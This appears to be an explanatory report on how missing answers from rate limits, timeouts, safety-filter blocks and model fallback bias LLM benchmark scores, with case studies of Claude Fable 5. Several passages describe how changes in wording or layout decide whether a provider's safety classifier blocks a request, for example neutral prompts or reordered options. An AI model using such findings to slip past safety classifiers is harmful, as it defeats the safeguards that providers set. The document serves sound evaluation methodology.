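When a provider throttles a request, it rejects the request before the model has written anything. The rejection therefore cannot depend on the model's reply, and sending the question again later is almost the same as asking it for the first time. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), retries requests that fail with recoverable errors indefinitely by default, with growing waits, according to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*.

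A timeout during generation is different because the model had started a reply that was too long to finish in time. If a second attempt happens to be shorter and finishes, the harness records the short reply and discards the long one.

Suppose half of a model's replies to a hard question are too long to finish within the time limit, and that these long replies are right 80% of the time and the short ones 60%. Without a time limit, the model would be right 70% of the time. With one attempt and up to three retries, the harness gets an answer 94% of the time, but always a short one, so only 60% of the answers are right. The retries fill in nearly all the missing answers but leave measured accuracy ten points too low, and a reader who sees the 94% answer rate would not suspect the error.

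The error could also go the other way. If the model writes its long replies when it can't solve the question, the short ones are more accurate and retrying inflates the score. The ARC Prize results don't show which direction is more common, because they compare easy puzzles with hard ones rather than short and long replies to the same question.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about a related problem in tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. If a bug crashes the agent only on certain kinds of task, retrying gives those tasks extra chances to succeed. UK AISI advises evaluators who retry in this way to check afterwards whether the retried tasks have significantly different results from the others. A difference would not prove that the retries caused it, since harder tasks may both crash more and fail more. For timeouts, a cleaner check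 is to rerun the affected questions with a much longer limit.

Many studies apply the same retry rule to rate limits and timeouts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which tested 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models, retried requests up to five times after "transient errors, such as rate limits or timeouts". The retries did no harm if most of those errors were rate limits, but the scores are biased towards short replies if many were timeouts. Readers would need separate counts of the two errors to know which was the case.

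ARC Prize traced its timeouts partly to the way it sent requests. Its harness waited for each complete reply instead of streaming it, and long reasoning exceeded the default time limits. OpenAI has since added a background mode for such requests. Unlike retrying, streaming and background mode let the long replies through.

### Throttling in timed agent tasks

An agent may call the model dozens of times in one task. Many benchmarks give the agent a fixed amount of time, so waiting for rate limits leaves it less time to do the task.

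Suppose an agent has 15 minutes to finish a task. It needs 40 model calls of 15 seconds each and three minutes to run its commands, for a total of 13 minutes. If throttling adds five seconds to the average call, the total rises to more than 16 minutes and the agent runs out of time. The same agent would finish on an account with higher rate limits.

This loss is easy to overlook because no results are missing. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, when a task reaches its limit, Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced so far instead of treating the task as an error. That work is nearly always marked incorrect. The answer rate stays at 100%, and the worst-case bounds shrink to a single figure, which is wrong.

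Inspect therefore also offers a working limit, which doesn't count time spent waiting for a rate limit or a free connection. UK AISI notes that for some providers, including Azure AI and Grok, working time includes retries made by the client library, so throttling can still use up those models' time. It also recommends keeping an ordinary time limit as a backstop, such as 30 minutes of clock time alongside 10 minutes of working time.

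A limit on tokens or on the number of model calls avoids the problem, since waiting uses up neither. Published evaluations use different kinds of limit, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) converted them all into approximate token budgets to compare them. The leaderboards for two widely used agent benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, specify no token limit.

### Runs that take days

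Rate limits can stretch a run from hours to days. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on hospital billing rules through consumer subscriptions. The researchers ran out of credits for Anthropic's models partway through a set of 13 tasks and had to wait for the quota to refresh, so the run took a couple of days. The OpenAI and Google models finished the same tasks without interruption.

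According to the study, such limits affect how long a test takes but not its accuracy. That holds as long as the model stays the same, but a provider can update a closed model or the software around it at any time, and the longer a run takes, the more likely an update is to happen during it. If the evaluator sends the questions subject by subject, an update halfway through will look like a difference between subjects. Shuffling the questions spreads the change across all subjects, though the score is then an average of two versions.

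Delays also mean that models in the same table are tested in different weeks. Yang and Wang collected their main results for 11 models from 11 to 13 October 2026 and for Gemini 4 Argon from 16 to 24 October. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* tested six models in mid-August and five newer ones in late September. Both papers give the dates, so readers can check them against a provider's list of updates. Berriche and colleagues recommend that every test of a closed model report the exact model identifier and the time of the run.

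### Fewer questions and fewer runs

Evaluators can avoid rate limits and high bills by sending fewer queries. Epoch AI, for example, did four runs instead of eight or more, and Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard tests agents on a 50-task version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Even at that size, one run cost $393.65 with GPT-4.1 and $477.65 with Claude Opus 4.1. At the same price per task, all 500 tasks would cost about $4,800 with Opus.

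Choosing questions at random doesn't bias the result, but using fewer of them makes it less precise. GPT-4.1 scored 44% on the 50 tasks and Opus 4.1 scored 42%, a difference of one task. The 95% margin of sampling error on each score is about 14 points either way, compared with a little over 4 for 500 tasks. This loss of precision affects expensive models most, and they often have the tightest rate limits too, so the scores that get the most attention may also be the least certain.

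An evaluator who uses only some of the questions has to select them before the run. Working down the list until the credit runs out selects questions by their position in the list, and keeping only the replies that arrive by the deadline selects them by the length of the reply.

### The 23 missing tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI left 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks out of its results for several models because it could not run them reliably on its own test machines. This shrinks the denominator just as dropping tasks that failed because of API errors would. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists the excluded tasks and gives GPT‑4.1's score as 54.6% without them and 52.1% if they count as wrong.

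OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, again omitting 23 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, released at about the same time, scored 74.5%. Anthropic scored its Claude 4 models on all 500 tasks and said in a footnote that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. GPT-5's score would be 71.5%, three points below Claude Opus 4.1's, if the omitted tasks all counted as wrong, and 76.1% if they all counted as solved.

To beat Opus 4.1 on the full set, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the 23 tasks, or 70%, slightly below its average on the other tasks. That seems quite possible, but the tasks that fail on one company's machines may not be typical. Even with all 500 tasks, a 0.4-point lead would be only two tasks, far less than the sampling error.

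Other evaluators used other subsets. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks before it got all 500 to work, and Epoch AI uses 484. OpenAI has since stopped reporting the benchmark because scores increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training.

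## What happens when the provider's safety filter blocks the question?

A safety filter blocks questions based on their content, unlike a rate limit or a server fault. Filters also differ between models from the same company. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra filters, went to everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the topics that trigger Fable's extra filters: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a copy of the model on its replies, and the development of frontier AI. An evaluator who runs a biology benchmark on Fable therefore measures the model and the filter together.

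### What the evaluator sees

If a safety classifier blocks the question, the evaluator receives an empty reply with zero output tokens. If the classifier stops the model during its reply, the text breaks off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises customers to discard this partial text. If an evaluator keeps it, the scoring program might extract a letter from the unfinished reasoning on a multiple-choice question and grade it as the model's answer.

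Both kinds of block return the stop reason "refusal", not an error code. Even a batch job, in which the evaluator submits many questions together, lists a blocked question as "succeeded". The reply includes the name of the model the evaluator requested and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but the category can be blank. Other software may relabel the block. For example, UK AISI's Inspect records it as "content_filter".

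A refusal by the model itself can look the same as a filter block. One page of Anthropic's documentation describes model refusals as ordinary text, while the company's billing guide lists the same stop reason for them as for a block. To count the two separately, an evaluator needs to save each reply's category and text as well as its stop reason.

The prompt template can also cause blocks. Anthropic's "reasoning_extraction" category covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning, for example in a scratchpad section before the answer. A benchmark whose template asks for such a section could lose questions on any subject. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

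Anthropic counts every blocked attempt towards the rate limit and charges for those in some categories, including biology. A second model automatically answers blocked requests in Anthropic's apps, but in the API they stay unanswered unless the customer turns this fallback on.

### Claude Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a benchmark a provider's safety filter can remove. In July 2026 they compared Fable 5 with two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave each model each question once, without worked examples or extended reasoning. A program checked the answers against a fixed key, so a grading model could not cause further failures.

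The provider's safety filter blocked between 8.0% and 99.4% of Fable's questions on six of the eight benchmarks, and none on the other two, which test how well models read medical scans. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark.

| Benchmark | Blocked for Fable 5 | Fable over attempted items | Fable over answered items | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
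| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | 73.8% | 80.2% | 67.2% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | 17.0% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 27.7% |

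On MedQA and PubMedQA, Fable ranks last of the four models if blocked questions count as wrong and first if they are excluded. Its lead on MedQA after exclusion is only 0.6 points, and the other models' scores still include the questions that were blocked for Fable. On both parts of MedXpertQA, Fable ranks first under either rule.

Judging by the logs, the filter caused the blocks, although Okonkwo and colleagues describe them as refusals and conclude that the new model is less willing to engage than its predecessors. Every block on RareBench came back without any text, as did 266 of the 305 on the text part of MedXpertQA. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so Fable had started to answer before the filter stopped it. All 1,945 blocked replies named Fable 5 as the model, which fits the API's default of leaving blocked questions unanswered.

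The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible, because Anthropic had said the classifier targeted dangerous research, such as designing pathogens, and the blocked questions were ordinary exam material. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". It wanted to release Fable for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier.

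At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is compatible with a 99% loss on RareBench because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. An evaluator therefore can't learn much about a benchmark on a single subject from an average over all customers.

### Which questions the filter removed

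MedQA contains questions from different stages of the US licensing exam. Step 1 covers basic science, such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, and the later steps cover patient care. Step 1 accounts for 92.3% of the blocked questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. This means the filter blocked about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. In the image part of MedXpertQA, the filter blocked about 29% of the basic-science questions and 4% of the others. Many of the blocked image questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor.

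*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous experiment, found a similar pattern on *MMLU*, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The filter blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology but only 11 of 15 from virology, the more dangerous subject. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject are too few for precise rates, but the difference between 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 45 is too large to be chance.

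The blocked answers were therefore not missing completely at random. Whether they bias the score also depends on how well Fable would have done on the blocked questions, which can be estimated from the other models' answers. Fable missed 258 MedQA questions, 222 because of blocks and 36 through wrong answers. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly. At most 36 of the 215 were questions Fable got wrong, so every other model correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 blocked questions (81%). Fable would presumably have got most of the blocked questions right, so its score of 79.7% badly understates its medical knowledge.

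The same calculation gives a different result on the harder benchmarks. All three other models were right on at most 121 of the 200 blocked PubMedQA questions and at most about 135 of the 305 blocked text questions from MedXpertQA. An evaluator can't apply an estimate of the missing accuracy from one benchmark to another, even for the same model and filter.

### The 104 recovered RareBench cases

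RareBench gives the model a list of a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Of the 1,122 cases, only six had usable answers after the blocks and one unreadable reply, and Fable put the right disease first in four of them. The study reports a score of 0.36% and describes it as based on six responses, but 0.36% is four out of all 1,122 cases. The full score could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.8%, depending on how many of the missing answers would have been right, so we can conclude almost nothing from this test about Fable's ability to diagnose rare diseases.

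The original prompt told the model to act as a clinical decision support system. To check whether this wording caused the blocks, Okonkwo and colleagues sent the 1,115 blocked cases again with a neutral prompt. The filter blocked 1,011 of them again. Fable answered the other 104 and ranked the right disease first in 41 (39.4%). The other three models scored between 20.9% and 27.7% on the full benchmark.

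These figures can't be compared, because the 104 cases are nothing like the full set. RareBench draws its cases from four collections, and the filter let through very different shares of each:

| Collection | Cases sent again | Blocked again | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 6 |

The study reports these rates for the original prompt, but they add up to the 1,011 blocks of the second run. RAMEDIS makes up more than half of the cases but only two of the 104 answers, while HMS makes up 7% of the cases and 40% of the answers. The blocked RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed were nearly all severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. The HMS cases that Fable answered were mostly autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood, such as lupus.

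If autoimmune diseases are easier to recognise from a list of symptoms, the other models might also have scored 39% or more on these 104 cases, but the study does not give their scores for them. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against reading the 39.4% as representative.

The disease area does not explain every block. Three of the cases, all from the same collection, are patients with Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. Fable answered two and the filter blocked the third. Neither the length of the symptom list nor the presence of symptoms linked to early death explained which cases the filter blocked.

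On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The July results therefore describe a filter that was replaced a few weeks later. *The LALA Benchmark*, published in October, still had 47 blocked answers. These included every variant of three questions, so rewording did not get those questions past the filter.

### GlobeBench: four Claude models lose 41% to 80% of the tasks

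Filters also affect subjects other than biology. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict how a software environment will respond to an action, such as what a database will return after a long series of edits. The study gave 1,632 tasks to 20 models. Filters blocked 3,696 replies, all from four Claude models.

| Model | Blocked | Score with blocks as failures | Score without blocked tasks | Range if only the blocked results are unknown |
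|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 (41.4%) | 26.4% | 44.9% | 26% to 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 (40.9%) | 21.6% | 36.6% | 22% to 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 (64.0%) | 15.9% | 44.2% | 16% to 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 (80.2%) | 7.3% | 36.8% | 7% to 88% |

If blocked tasks count as failures, Opus 5 scores below the older Opus 4.8, which had no blocked tasks and scored 20.0%. Excluding them puts Opus 5 within a point of the newer Opus 5.5. The leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 49.6%, which is within the range of all four Claude models.

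Anthropic attributed 99.4% of the blocks to a restriction on harmful cyber content. The tasks cover office software, customer-service conversations, games, science and code. Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber classifiers can flag harmless work. The message gives only the policy area, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of a task triggered the block.

Again, some kinds of task were blocked much more often than others. For Fable 5.1, the filter blocked 71% of the code tasks but only 3% of the games, on which the 20 models did best overall. For Opus 5, it blocked 73% of the long-range tasks, which depend on an event more than 40 turns back, and 41% of the short-range ones. Across all models, the success rate was 11.4% on long-range tasks and 42.3% on short-range tasks. Long-range tasks make up 73% of the benchmark but only about 56% of the tasks the filter let Opus 5 answer,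 so its score of 44.2% probably overstates how well it would have done on the whole benchmark.

Saban and colleagues count blocks as failures because a simulator that returns nothing is useless for training an agent. They also publish the scores without the blocked tasks, but warn that these scores depend on which tasks passed the filter and can't be compared with other models' scores.

Filters also change the comparison between closed and open models. The 12 closed models in the test gave no usable response in 19.3% of cases, almost entirely because of the Claude blocks, while the six general-purpose open-weight models had one such case out of 9,792. If missing responses count as failures, the closed models succeeded 23.5% of the time and the open ones 15.3%. Excluding the missing responses raises the closed models' rate to 29.2% and widens the gap from 8 to 14 percentage points.

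### EnigmaForge: blocks beside transport failures

Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, hid logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, and gave 600 of them to 25 models. One of his scores, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the hidden facts a model recovered without adding false ones. His leaderboard counts every missing answer as zero. The last column below instead averages F1 over only the puzzles each model answered.

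| Model | Answered | Blocked by filter | Transport failures | F1 over all 600 | F1 over answered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 550 | 0 | 50 | 0.906 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 445 | 155 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 443 | 0 | 157 | 0.628 | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 206 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 585 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.99 |

Fable 5.1 came last, with a score of 0.023, because the filter let through only 14 puzzles. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on those, and several were among the hardest in the set. The 0.023 therefore has little to do with its ability to solve the puzzles, though results on 14 puzzles chosen by a filter can't show that it is the best model.

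Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, returned no answer on almost the same number of puzzles, but for different reasons. Retries or another host could probably recover most of Kimi's missing answers, but not Sonnet's. A leaderboard that shows only the answer rate, 74% for both, would hide this difference.

Transport failures also kept GPT-6 Astra out of first place. It ranks sixth by F1 over all 600 puzzles, behind GPT-6 Sol, which answered every puzzle and scored 0.966. On the puzzles it answered, Astra scored 0.99, ahead of Sol, but that score probably overstates its performance because its failures were concentrated at the highest difficulty level.

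The filter could block or allow the same puzzle depending on how Eisner presented it. It blocked Claude Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles in formal notation, but on only 56 of the 480 in prose. Eisner marks the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds and argues that counting blocks as failures partly ranks models by their filters.

### No fixed block rate for a model

The models that lose the most tasks differ between the two benchmarks. Fable 5.1 lost 41% of the tasks in GlobeBench and 97.5% in EnigmaForge. Opus 5.5 also lost 41% in GlobeBench but answered 591 of the 600 puzzles in EnigmaForge. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This was true in EnigmaForge, but in GlobeBench the filter blocked Opus 5 more often than Fable 5.1. Evaluators therefore have to measure the block rate on the benchmark they are using.

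In many evaluations, models refuse very few questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages and counted replies in which the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Among 3,600 open-ended answers per model, the rate was 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4, 0.03% for o4-mini and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Refusals at these rates can change a score by less than half a point. But 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, where its refusal rates were 1.5% and 2%. The count includes no Claude models and covers refusals written in the reply, so it doesn't show how a filter like Fable's would have treated the same questions.

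### The newest models

Safety filters still block answers from models released in late 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) again describes one underlying model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models plan or control a robot's actions, a filter blocked Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 of the single-turn episodes, 27 of them from one laboratory task that involved mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each lost five first answers, all in a single task about a fridge. Long agent tasks give a filter many chances to interrupt, and when Fable 5.2 controlled the robot step by step, a filter cut off at least one of its turns in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes.

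Small changes in wording or layout can determine whether a safety filter blocks a question. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In one task, the filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. Two evaluators who used the same questions but listed the options in a different order could therefore report very different answer rates for Opus 5.5. The older Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 answered every call. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis.

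*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found a similar effect with harmless lists of forty digits. Requests to Fable 5.1 were never blocked when the digits had no spaces between them, but 44% were blocked under the category "cyber" when they did. The researchers saw no blocks when they checked again in November, so a published block rate can go out of date within weeks.

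## Whose score is it when a second model answers the blocked questions?

When a filter blocks a question to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that rejects far fewer questions. Anthropic calls this fallback. The evaluator gets an answer to nearly every question, but the answers come from two models. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 wrote about two in five of the correct answers counted in one of Fable 5's published scores.

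### How a blocked question reaches the second model

Anthropic's own apps, including its programming agent Claude Code, fall back automatically. According to the news article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which tasks Opus had worked on.

An evaluator using the API has to turn fallback on. In June 2026 this meant naming a second model in the request. Anthropic has since added a default setting that chooses the second model according to the kind of block. Either way, the API sends the question to Fable first and, if a safety classifier blocks it, sends the same request to the second model. The evaluator gets a single reply, whose "model" field names the model that answered, and the usage record lists every attempt. An evaluator can name up to three fallback models,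 which the API tries in order. If they all decline, the API returns the last refusal.

Okonkwo and colleagues did not see Opus 4.8 answer blocked questions in their biomedical study, although Anthropic's release documentation had described it as doing so. This was because fallback is off by default in the API.

Even with fallback on, a rate limit or server error on Fable comes back as an error, because Anthropic triggers fallback only when a classifier blocks a request. If the second model has hit its rate limit, the API skips it and returns Fable's refusal, so the records can make a rate-limit failure look like a provider block.

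Once a conversation has fallen back to the second model, the API sends later turns straight to that model for about an hour. These turns lack the usual handover marker because no model declined them. An evaluator who counts markers will therefore miss some of the turns that Opus wrote, though the usage record still shows them.

If a reply is blocked partway through, what happens next depends on whether the evaluator requested streaming. With streaming, the second model continues from the text Fable had already written, so the answer contains text from both models. Without streaming, the second model starts again without access to Fable's text.

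Fallback also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect can request fallback and log which model served each reply, but only through Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores the setting and prints a warning for batch jobs and for Claude models on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. If two evaluators run the same benchmark with the same command, one could therefore get an answer from Opus and the other a refusal, which typically scores zero.

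OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, retries the same model when a request is blocked. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran twelve models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming and system administration tasks. OpenAI's filter interrupted GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 trials. After Codex's retries, 25 of those trials ran to completion, 23 of them successfully. Retrying may give the model extra chances to get past the filter, but the result still comes from one model.

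### What a blended score measures

Let b be the second model's accuracy on the blocked questions, with r and a as before. The score with fallback, or blended score, is

blended score = r·a + (1 − r)·b

This is the formula for full accuracy with b in place of m, the accuracy the first model would have had on the missing questions. The error of the blended score is therefore (1 − r)(b − m).

In the example with 200 questions, the closed model got 136 of 160 right and the other 40 answers were missing. Suppose a filter blocked those 40 questions and a second model gets 24 of them right. The blended score is 160/200, or 80%. If the closed model would have got 30 of the 40 right, its full accuracy is 83%. The blended score is three points too low, while counting the blocked questions as wrong gives 68%, which is 15 points too low.

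If the second model does no better on the blocked questions than the first would have, the blended score can't exceed the first model's full accuracy. It is never lower than the score that counts the blocked questions as wrong (68% in the example), so it gives a tighter lower bound on full accuracy. If the second model does better, the blended score overstates the first model's ability. This could happen when a provider's filter is strict on its newest model but the previous model is nearly as good.

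### Fable 5's scores in June 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and published blended scores. Fable scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. It ranked first, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

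On Humanity's Last Exam, 9% of the questions fell back to Opus 4.8, and the blended score was 53%. If the fallbacks counted as failures, Fable would score between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of them Opus got right. Opus scored a little under 46% on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the blocked questions, it contributed roughly four points, and Fable would still lead with about 49%.

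Fallback also affects the measured gap between Fable and Opus. If Opus gives the same answers as the fallback that it gives in its own run, the two models tie on the blocked questions, and Fable's whole lead comes from the other 91%. A seven-point lead overall then corresponds to a lead of 7.7 points on the questions Fable answered. Blending therefore understates a new model's lead over its predecessor if the new model would also have led on the blocked questions.

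Vals AI, another company that tests models, published scores under both rules. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the blended score on GPQA Diamond as 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures lowered it to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, and dropped Fable from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of all questions that Opus answered correctly in Fable's place.

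The two scores also put bounds on Fable's own accuracy. Opus must have received between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, since only 6.8% of the final answers were wrong. Fable answered the rest and got 55.56% of the whole set right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was between 89% and 100%. Its 94th place therefore reflects the filter rather than its knowledge of science.

On the Vals Index, the company's overall score, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Fable scored 75.1% with fallback and 74.9% when refusals counted as failures. A reader who saw only the overall score would not know that the model had lost more than a third of a science benchmark.

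Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives the number of tasks with fallback for two benchmarks, from which the last column below follows.

| Benchmark (Fable 5.1) | Tasks with fallback | Blended score | Fallback counted as failure | Success rate on tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

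On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone. Another 195 tasks involved fallback to a second model, and 32 of those passed. Fable 5.1's score is 11% if all the fallback tasks count as failures, 23% if their passes count, and 42% if they are excluded. The 42% may overstate the model's ability, because the filter may have let through the easier tasks.

The choice of second model also affects comparisons over time. Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1. The blended score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 80.5% for Fable 5 to 85.0% for Fable 5.1, and some of that gain may come from a better fallback rather than from Fable.

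ARC Prize produced no verified score for Fable 5. It declined to run its tests because Anthropic required all users to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the private test questions.

### Tasks that two models share

On a multiple-choice question, fallback usually replaces one model's answer with another's. An agent task takes many model calls, so Opus may handle a few steps and Fable the rest. Counting every such task as a failure discards Fable's work, but counting it as Fable's success credits Fable with Opus's steps.

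*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on long professional tasks, such as preparing financial workbooks or instructions for machine tools. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of some tasks. They separated the tasks that Fable had done alone from those in which Opus had taken part, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports:

| Agent and tasks | Pass rate |
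|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it did alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, all tasks | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, all tasks | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, all tasks | 24.0% |

These figures are not quite consistent. According to the article, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but a weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% equals 22.0% only if about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have defined the two shares differently. Fallback does not change the ranking here. GPT-5.5 leads Fable by two points on all tasks, and it scored 23.8% in the comparison with the tasks that Fable did alone. With about 150 tasks, both gaps are well within sampling error.

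The fallback rate can differ between evaluators. Anthropic reported in its system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Davidovich and colleagues found fallback in 27.6% of 801 trials.

Anthropic ran Fable at its maximum reasoning effort and averaged five trials, according to the agency Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card. Davidovich and colleagues used the lower "high" setting in Claude Code and ran each task three times at each of three security levels. At the strictest level, the agent had limited internet access and could not write to most of the file system. An agent under these limits might try workarounds that could trigger a filter. The researchers found no general rise in refusals under the stricter policies, but their count excluded requests that Opus successfully took over.

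In their logs, Fable served every request in 72.4% of the trials, Opus served every request in 12.9%, and both models served requests in the remaining 14.7%. Fallback did not always produce an answer. In a protein design task, Opus was already serving every request when it refused the same content itself.

A change in the filter may explain part of the difference between 20.9% and 27.6%. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its June launch and later released it again with added safeguards. Mercor, which makes benchmarks of professional work, tested both releases on its programming benchmark, APEX-SWE. It reported a score of 65.5% for the June release in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and 54.8% for the second release in *fable 5 is back heres what changed*.

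Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score fell by only two points on tasks that involve connecting software systems, and barely changed on Mercor's general agent benchmark. Mercor attributes the lost points to the safeguards. A leaderboard that kept the June score would have overstated the score customers could get from the second release by almost eleven points.

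### The same prompts in three configurations

In most of these tests, the evaluator changed more than the fallback setting. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran a cleaner comparison by sending identical prompts to Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone, and Fable with Opus as the fallback. They showed models how a hidden program had transformed some strings of zeros and ones, and asked for its output on a new string. Each of the 120 tasks came in nine versions, with zero to eight examples.

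Fable's filter blocked 16% of the 1,080 prompts as a cyber risk, although the strings contained no code or instructions. Opus refused one prompt. The table shows the results for the version with all eight examples.

| Configuration | Correct out of 120 | Accuracy if tasks without an answer count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 107, with 12 blocked | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | about 89 | 74% |
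| Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback | 110 | 92% |

Fable was right on 107 of the 108 tasks it answered, or 99%. The fallback configuration, in which a second model answers the tasks blocked for Fable, tied for first place with Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Fable alone would rank below both if its blocked tasks counted as wrong.

The researchers also combined the first two runs afterward, using Fable's answer where it gave one and Opus's where the filter blocked Fable. This gave 109 correct answers, one fewer than the live fallback, so the service works as documented. An evaluator who has run both models separately can therefore estimate the blended score without another run.

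In the combined results, Opus got only two of the twelve blocked tasks right. Fable would probably have done better, since among the other 108 tasks it solved at least 20 that Opus missed. Fable's accuracy on all 120 tasks could be anywhere from 89% to 99%, and the blended 92% is near the bottom of that range. Opus's answers made the results nearly complete but did little to show what Fable could do.

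Small differences between the configurations mean little, because Fable repeated its earlier answer only 86% of the time when the researchers sent the same prompts again a few hours later. Even with fallback, 43 of the 1,080 prompts went unanswered, 38 of them because the second model also refused.

### Fable against Mythos

Anthropic can measure the filter's effect directly, because Mythos 5 is the same model without Fable's safety classifiers. If Fable runs with fallback, the gap between the two versions' scores is full accuracy minus the blended score, or (1 − r)(m − b).

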